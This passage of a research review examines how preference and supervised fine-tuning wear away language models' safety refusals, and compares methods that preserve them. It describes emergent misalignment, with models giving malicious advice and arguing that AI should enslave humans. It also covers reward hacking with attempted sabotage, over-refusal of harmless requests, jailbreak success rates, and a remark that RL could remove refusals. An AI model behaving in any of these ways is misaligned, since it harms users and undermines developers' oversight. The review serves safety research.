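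The measured loss also depended heavily on the test. Training on UltraFeedback lowered the model's score by 11.7 points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on XSTest. Testing only on AdvBench would have made the problem look fairly mild.

CapTrack (Thede et al.) found much smaller losses among larger models that companies had already post-trained. After DPO on the legal mixture, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models, relative to the starting models. The test contains only 200 unsafe prompts, so the Qwen drop is about two prompts at most and could easily be noise, while the Llama drop is less likely to be. Model size made no clear difference.

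In CapTrack, models lost more of their refusals of unsafe requests when Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with Tülu 3's general-purpose data, so narrow data wasn't the problem there either. This fits the results from UltraFeedback, which is also general-purpose. A broad dataset that rewards helpful answers may weaken refusals more than a narrow one about contracts and case law, because it includes more situations in which a model might refuse.

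The same concern applies to preference data that teaches other skills. For example, training on Geng and colleagues' pairs from weak models made Tülu easier to jailbreak. Razin and colleagues found that even training on pairs meant to teach refusals can make a model refuse less.

### Safety behaviour that survived

Preference training doesn't always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, acting as agents with simulated tools. Safety in these tasks mostly means taking care with legitimate requests. Refusing can be the dangerous choice, for example when someone asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

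In one task, a user asks for a patient's dose of the drug metformin to be increased but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing medical order. After DPO on pairs ranked by safety, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose. Plaut then trained the safer models with DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

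Here S is a model trained only on safety, H is one trained only on helpfulness, and (S, H) is one trained on safety and then helpfulness. Persistence is zero if the second stage completely undid the first and one if it did no harm. For example, safety scores of 2.5 out of 3 for S, 1.3 for H and 2.3 for (S, H) would give a persistence of 0.83. Measured persistence averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across individual models and values of β.

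DPO's reference model can't easily explain this. The second stage started from the safety-trained model and used it as the reference, which might have preserved the safe behaviour. But the first stage also used its starting model as the reference, and that stage changed the models' behaviour much more.

The data is a more plausible explanation. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, and the helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). Pairs ranked by helpfulness therefore provided little consistent training signal toward less safe responses. This low correlation resembles the independence condition in Cho and colleagues' theory, although that theory concerns reinforcement learning.

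This result warrants caution. The second stage raised helpfulness only slightly, so it may have been too weak to undo anything, a possibility Plaut doesn't rule out. In the reverse order, safety training wiped out nearly all the gains from earlier helpfulness training. Across all the trained models, safer ones also tended to be less helpful (R² = 0.77), even though the training data included answers that scored well on both.

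Plaut's result also doesn't conflict with the loss of refusals in chat models. The agents learned to check before acting, and a model can do that and still be fairly helpful, but a chat model can't both refuse a harmful request and comply with it.

### Why refusals may be fragile

One likely weakness is that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even a model with no safety training becomes much safer if someone starts its answer with a refusal. It also reports that fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the first few tokens more than those of later ones.

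Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "I can't" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, then continues accordingly. Fine-tuning raises the score of "Sure" by 3 relative to "I can't" and changes nothing else. The model now refuses 49% of the time. If the answers are 200 tokens long, KL(π0‖π) on this prompt is about 0.003 per token, so a developer who monitored the average distance would probably miss the change.

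SFT on a narrow task can easily cause such a shift, because almost every training answer begins by doing what the prompt asks. The nutrition models that answered a greeting with an amount of carbohydrate had learned an extreme version of this habit.

The first words of an answer also matter when testing models. Cho and colleagues began every answer with "Let's think step by step", so none of their models could open with a refusal. This makes refusing harder for a model whose refusals depend on its first words, and it may have made all the models look less safe than they would in normal use.

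Refusals may also depend on a small part of what the network computes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control whether it refuses. Adding that direction makes refusals more likely. Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, so researchers can find a refusal direction in them too. But steering their post-trained versions with that direction had only a limited effect, because post-training had changed the direction. Later fine-tuning might disrupt refusals by changing it again.

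That explanation is still speculative, and one check in *Similar Models Learn Differently* didn't support it. The paper compared two versions of the small OLMo model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and text about safety for the other. The two refused at similar rates after SFT, but the same DPO training lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text version and 24.0 points in the safety-text version. The models' activations along the refusal direction didn't clearly distinguish the two.

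The amount of change didn't explain the difference either. In a single pair of runs, DPO changed the weights of both versions by about 0.17% per layer and changed their internal activations by similar amounts. Two models can therefore refuse equally often before fine-tuning, change by similar amounts during it, and still lose different amounts of their safety behaviour. A refusal test beforehand wouldn't have shown which model was more vulnerable.

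The safety text described harmful situations, gave unsafe draft answers and criticised them. Another version of the model ended its pretraining on general discussion of norms and AI behaviour, which contained more explicit refusal phrases but gave no consistent protection. The researchers suggest that refusals based on reasoning about harm may be harder to erode than refusals based on stock phrases, though they haven't established this.

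The version that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were, so it wasn't clearly safer. The benefit shrank to almost nothing in the model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, where the same amount of safety text was a much smaller share of the total.

Training can also weaken refusals directly. If people or AI systems rate an answer above a refusal, DPO trains the model to favour the answer. Under a verifiable reward, a refusal scores zero, as does "I don't know". But a model rarely refuses a maths problem, so the sampled answers include few refusals for training to discourage. This may be why reinforcement learning on maths does relatively little damage to refusals. The protection depends on the task and reward, and someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could use reinforcement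 learning to reward compliance.

### When narrow training changes more than refusals

Some narrow training data has much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class.

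Both cases used SFT on answers containing the same code, so neither the loss function nor the code can explain the difference. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the answers. It still refused many harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could miss the change.

Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes it in a reasoning model rewarded for bad answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

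## Using a model's own answers to keep its safety behaviour

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have the data used to train it to refuse harmful requests. But the model already refuses most of these requests, so they can collect its answers to them before fine-tuning starts. Mixing these answers into the data for the new task is rehearsal with safety examples.

### Safety examples as rehearsal

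In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model invent safety-related requests and answer them. They removed duplicates, off-topic requests and requests with very high or low perplexity. They then checked the answers with a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe answers, and revised the flagged ones to make them safe. These examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and half of them used revised answers where there were enough.

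They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including maths and medical questions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, averaged over the five tasks:

| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
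| The model's own examples, revised | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Of the four models, only OLMo 2 had its original safety data published by its developers. Mixing in that data gave 0.60%, about the same as mixing in the model's own examples.

Revising the unsafe answers mattered more than who wrote the answers. When Llama was trained on data that included its own unrevised answers, 5.91% of its responses were harmful, barely fewer than with no safety data. Dropping the unsafe answers from the training data lowered the rate to 4.99%, while revising them lowered it to 0.58%. Under 10% of the examples needed revision, yet they provided nearly all the protection, presumably because dropping them leaves only requests that the model already handles well. OLMo 2 had fewer unsafe answers to correct, and its unrevised answers worked almost as well as the revised ones.

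This also limits the theory behind the method. Write D_s for the requests in the original safety data, μ_s for the answers in that data, and D̂ for the requests that the model invents. The distance from the original data to the self-written data is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Fang and colleagues assume that the last term is negligible because the model learned its safety training well. The results for Llama suggest that this assumption can be wrong.

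Accuracy on the new task usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of resolving pronouns. More safety data could also make a model less safe. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks, measured after maths training, rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the extra data, but the supply of revised answers may also have run out.

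Their two measures, task accuracy and harmful answers, can't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The answers in the safety examples came from a public dataset. In one version of the training, the models learned to copy these answers. In another, the answers served only as text on which the models learned to match the starting model's scores for every possible next token.

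Compared with the starting model, training Mistral to copy supplied refusals lowered its compliance with harmful requests by an average of 51.1 points, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous by 53.4 points. Training it to match the starting model's scores changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Matching therefore preserves the starting model's standard of caution, including its mistakes, whereas copying teaches a new one. Models trained either way performed similarly on the new tasks, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the difference.

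### Penalties on safety prompts

Matching the starting model on safety prompts is a form of KL penalty. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared such a penalty with six other methods. They trained Qwen3-8B to give subtly harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

Simply mixing in these examples slightly worsened the model's behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned less of the new task. The best compromises came from a KL penalty on the examples and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers.

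A reader of the post asked why the penalty did so much better than mixing in examples. Either the starting model didn't write the examples, or copying them gave noisier updates than the penalty did, as in Marek and colleagues' rehearsal experiment. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly argues for using the aligned model's full output distribution instead of a fixed refusal.

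In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answers were always correct. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding examples of disagreement stopped this on greatest common divisors only when the examples covered that same topic, not more distant subjects such as capital cities. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar limit in a privacy task, where generic safety data didn't reliably prevent the damage even with four times as much of it as task data.

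A penalty can also apply to the new task's own prompts, but there it directly opposes learning the task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. A KL penalty on this data cut misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.6%, averaged over the four datasets. But when they used the same penalty on an arithmetic task in which the symbols had swapped meanings, the model learned essentially nothing. It could still learn from questions in Faroese, so how much the penalty hinders learning depends on how far the task departs from what the model already does.

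Mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless exchanges reduced misaligned answers to 2.2% when the answers in those exchanges came from a public dataset, and to 1.9% when they came from the starting model. These figures come from single runs, so the difference between them is too small to mean much. Using the model's own answers more clearly reduced incoherent replies, from 18.5% to 14.5%.

### Teaching refusals in the model's own words

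Some reasoning models have already lost part of their safety behaviour, so preserving their current answers isn't enough. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, assume that such a model can still recognise harm. For harmful requests, they tell a frozen copy of the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and reply. For harmless requests, they record its normal answers. They use a guard model to discard unsafe responses, then train the original model on the rest, leaving out the added instruction.

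The instruction is essential because filtering alone favours easy requests. Lee and colleagues tested a version without the instruction, which kept a request only if five sampled answers were all safe. A request that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing this filter, but one it answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance (0.5⁵). On Qwen3-8B, filtering alone raised the average failure rate over four safety tests from 19.6% to 21.3%. Adding the instruction lowered it to 4.5%. GR-SAP's results with dropped and revised answers are also consistent with filtering favouring easy requests.

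Discarding unsafe answers and keeping the safe ones in their old proportions is the smallest change that makes a model always safe, by the same identity that Shenfeld and colleagues used for right answers. The refusal instruction departs from this ideal because it makes some safe answers more common relative to others. Let w be the factor by which the instruction raises each safe answer's probability. The extra distance from the starting model, in KL(new‖start), is at most

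$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}\right)$$

If two safe answers are equally common and the instruction triples the probability of one without changing the other, the limit is 0.22 and the actual extra distance is 0.13. If it triples both, the extra distance is zero.

Training on another model's safety answers often damaged reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size. But such answers sometimes made a model safer than its own answers did. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a failure rate of 13.6% after training on 1,000 selected answers from a larger model, compared with 19.1% after training on its own, although the larger model's answers left its reasoning score three points lower.

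Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use fresh answers instead. In their method, OPSA, the student answers each request and a frozen copy of the starting model, with a safety instruction in its prompt, corrects it token by token. On harmless requests, the teacher's instruction encourages a helpful answer. These are my calculations of the averages over their five models, in per cent:

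| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain (an external teacher's answers) | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

OPSA had the best balance, but both methods based on a model's own answers made models refuse far more harmless requests than before. Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none of the requests in one harmless set to refusing 21% of them after OPSA.

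OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe can't be credited to fresh answers alone, because Fu and colleagues also compared full token distributions, gave the teacher an instruction for harmless requests, and searched 30 candidate safety instructions. They chose the one with the highest teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one.

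Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B suggests that fresh answers matter less. On-policy self-distillation gave a failure rate of 28.9% and a reasoning score of 45.7%, against 29.7% and 44.0% for ThinkSafe. When they replaced copying on harmless requests with a penalty on KL(π0‖π), ThinkSafe's failure rate fell to 26.4% and its reasoning score rose to 45.5%. This version took about 3.5 hours, including writing the data, compared with 37 hours of training for on-policy self-distillation. Fu and colleagues updated all the weights, which may have made stored answers more damaging, whereas Lee and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters.

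### Do more natural refusals last longer?

Refusals could also be easier to keep if the safety training used text the model was already likely to generate. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are an isolated behaviour that is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In their sample, about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same five words.

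They taught three pretrained models to handle harmful requests, using stock refusals, ordinary answers from each model's instruction-tuned version, or answers in which that version analysed why the request was harmful. They then trained the models on 10,000 harmless instructions with no safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this last stage:

| Safety answers | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
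|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Ordinary answers | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations of the harm | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Models trained on explanations ended up the safest, partly because they started out the safest. The Qwen and Mistral models lost more of their safety after learning from explanations than after learning from ordinary answers, though a model that starts out safer can also lose more.

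Zhang and colleagues measured naturalness by the original model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's safety answers. Lower perplexity was associated with a smaller rise in harmfulness. The correlations within the three set-ups ranged from 0.49 to 0.67, which would account for 24% to 45% of the variation. When the set-ups were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.28, which would account for about 8%. Perplexity may help a developer choose between candidate answers for one model, but it can't replace a safety test.

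Training on a model's own answers also gave little lasting protection in DPO. A Mistral model trained on pairs of its own answers gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests. After fine-tuning on the harmless instructions, that rose to 71.3%, compared with 75.4% for standard pairs. The choice of safety answers probably matters less than whether later fine-tuning includes any safety examples.

### When repeated self-training erodes refusals

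*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) is the main counterexample to the idea that a model's own answers keep it safe. The study used two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, and 20 harmful requests that both initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the current model with a harmless cue in its prompt, such as a word of praise. Each updated model became the next teacher.

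When the teacher wrote the answers, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. When the student wrote them, compliance reached only 47% to 57% with the same cue, although another harmless cue raised Qwen3's compliance to 73%. These on-policy runs also used lower learning rates and many more passes over the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. For each run, the researchers considered only checkpoints that still wrote coherently and reported the one with the highest combined compliance and harmfulness scores on held-out requests. The figures are therefore close to the worst point in each run.

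Compliance fell slightly after ordinary SFT on the 20 original safe answers. It also did not rise when the teacher stayed frozen and the model kept training on those answers. The earlier rise therefore came from the loop between the teacher and the model.

As in the two-peaked model, a moving teacher can compound a small shift. If the cue raised the odds of a compliant opening by half, a rate of 5% would rise to 7.3% with a fixed teacher. With a moving teacher, the increase would repeat each round, and the rate would reach 75% after ten rounds.

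The mechanism must be more complicated, because the harmless cues at first left compliance unchanged or lowered it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens and that the loop amplifies this shift. Consistent with this, the change from the starting model was concentrated in those tokens. Perhaps the cue encourages openings that are harmless at first but lead to compliance once the model has drifted.

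The protective methods all keep something in place that the loop doesn't:

| Method | Who writes the answers | What checks them | What the model learns to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-SAP | The starting model | A guard model, with revision | Stored answers |
| ThinkSafe | The starting model, told to refuse harmful requests | A guard model | Stored answers |
| OPSA | The current model | Nothing | A frozen teacher, told to refuse harmful requests |
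| KL penalty on safety prompts | Whoever supplied the safety data | The choice of data | The frozen starting model |
| Repeated self-distillation | The current model, with or without the cue | Nothing | A teacher that changes after every update |

Rehearsal corrects a drifting model because its stored answers stay fixed. In the loop, the target changes with the model, and once the model starts writing unsafe answers, it trains on them. OPSA doesn't filter its fresh answers, but its frozen teacher still favours refusal after the student has begun to comply. A moving teacher isn't always harmful either, since compliance stayed about the same or fell when the teacher's prompt told it not to help. The danger seems to arise when the teacher moves and neither its prompt nor a filter favours refusal, though nobody has tested each of these conditions separately.

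The choice of requests also matters. In early trials, random harmless requests alone didn't weaken safety behaviour, although specially selected harmless ones could. Mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones didn't reliably prevent the loss. With 15 harmless and 5 harmful requests, Qwen3's compliance still rose to 72% when the teacher wrote the answers, but fell to 14% when the student wrote them.

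### What to measure before and after fine-tuning

A developer should first save the starting model and its answers to both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Both sets are needed because Mistral's large safety gain in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment came with an equally large rise in needless refusals. The test requests should cover subjects missing from the safety training data, since Azarbal and colleagues found that protection often didn't spread to distant topics. There should also be many of them, because a model that complies with none of 300 harmful requests could still have a true compliance rate of about 1%.

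If the plan includes safety examples, a guard model should check them for unsafe answers. Measuring the starting model's perplexity on them takes little compute and can warn of an unfamiliar style. Before self-distillation begins, the developer can measure how the extra information changes the teacher's answers, but that test would not have flagged Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cues. A short trial run on the real data is more informative, particularly since *Similar Models Learn Differently* found that models with similar refusal rates can lose different amounts of safety.

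After training, the same requests should go to the new model, and a judge should read each answer in full. Measuring KL(π0‖π) over the first 10 to 30 tokens of replies to harmful requests can reveal changes that an average over the whole answer would hide. The judge still needs to read past the opening, because *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that a reply can start as a refusal and then drift into something else. Internal measurements can't replace reading the answers either, since some of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models became safer even as their refusal direction moved further from the original.

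Testing a model with only one attempt per request can make it look much safer than it is. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkSafe complied on only 1.4% of attempts with human-written jailbreaks, but at least one attempt succeeded for 91% of the harmful behaviours. They also started replies with compliant words to see whether the model would recover. OPSA resisted this attack well, but did worse than ThinkSafe on three of five models against an attacker that kept revising its prompts.

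Tests of ability don't show whether a model has kept its safety behaviour. The models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments kept their scores on grade-school maths and instruction-following while their refusal rates fell sharply. Refusal tests miss some problems too, so a developer should also ask open-ended questions outside the new task to check for emergent misalignment, and unanswerable questions to check whether the model still answers "I don't know".

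When training has several stages, each new checkpoint needs comparing with the original model as well as the previous checkpoint. On a test of 440 requests with a compliance rate near 30%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 2-point rise in one stage could easily be noise. Ten such rises would add up to 20 points, though none would look alarming on its own.
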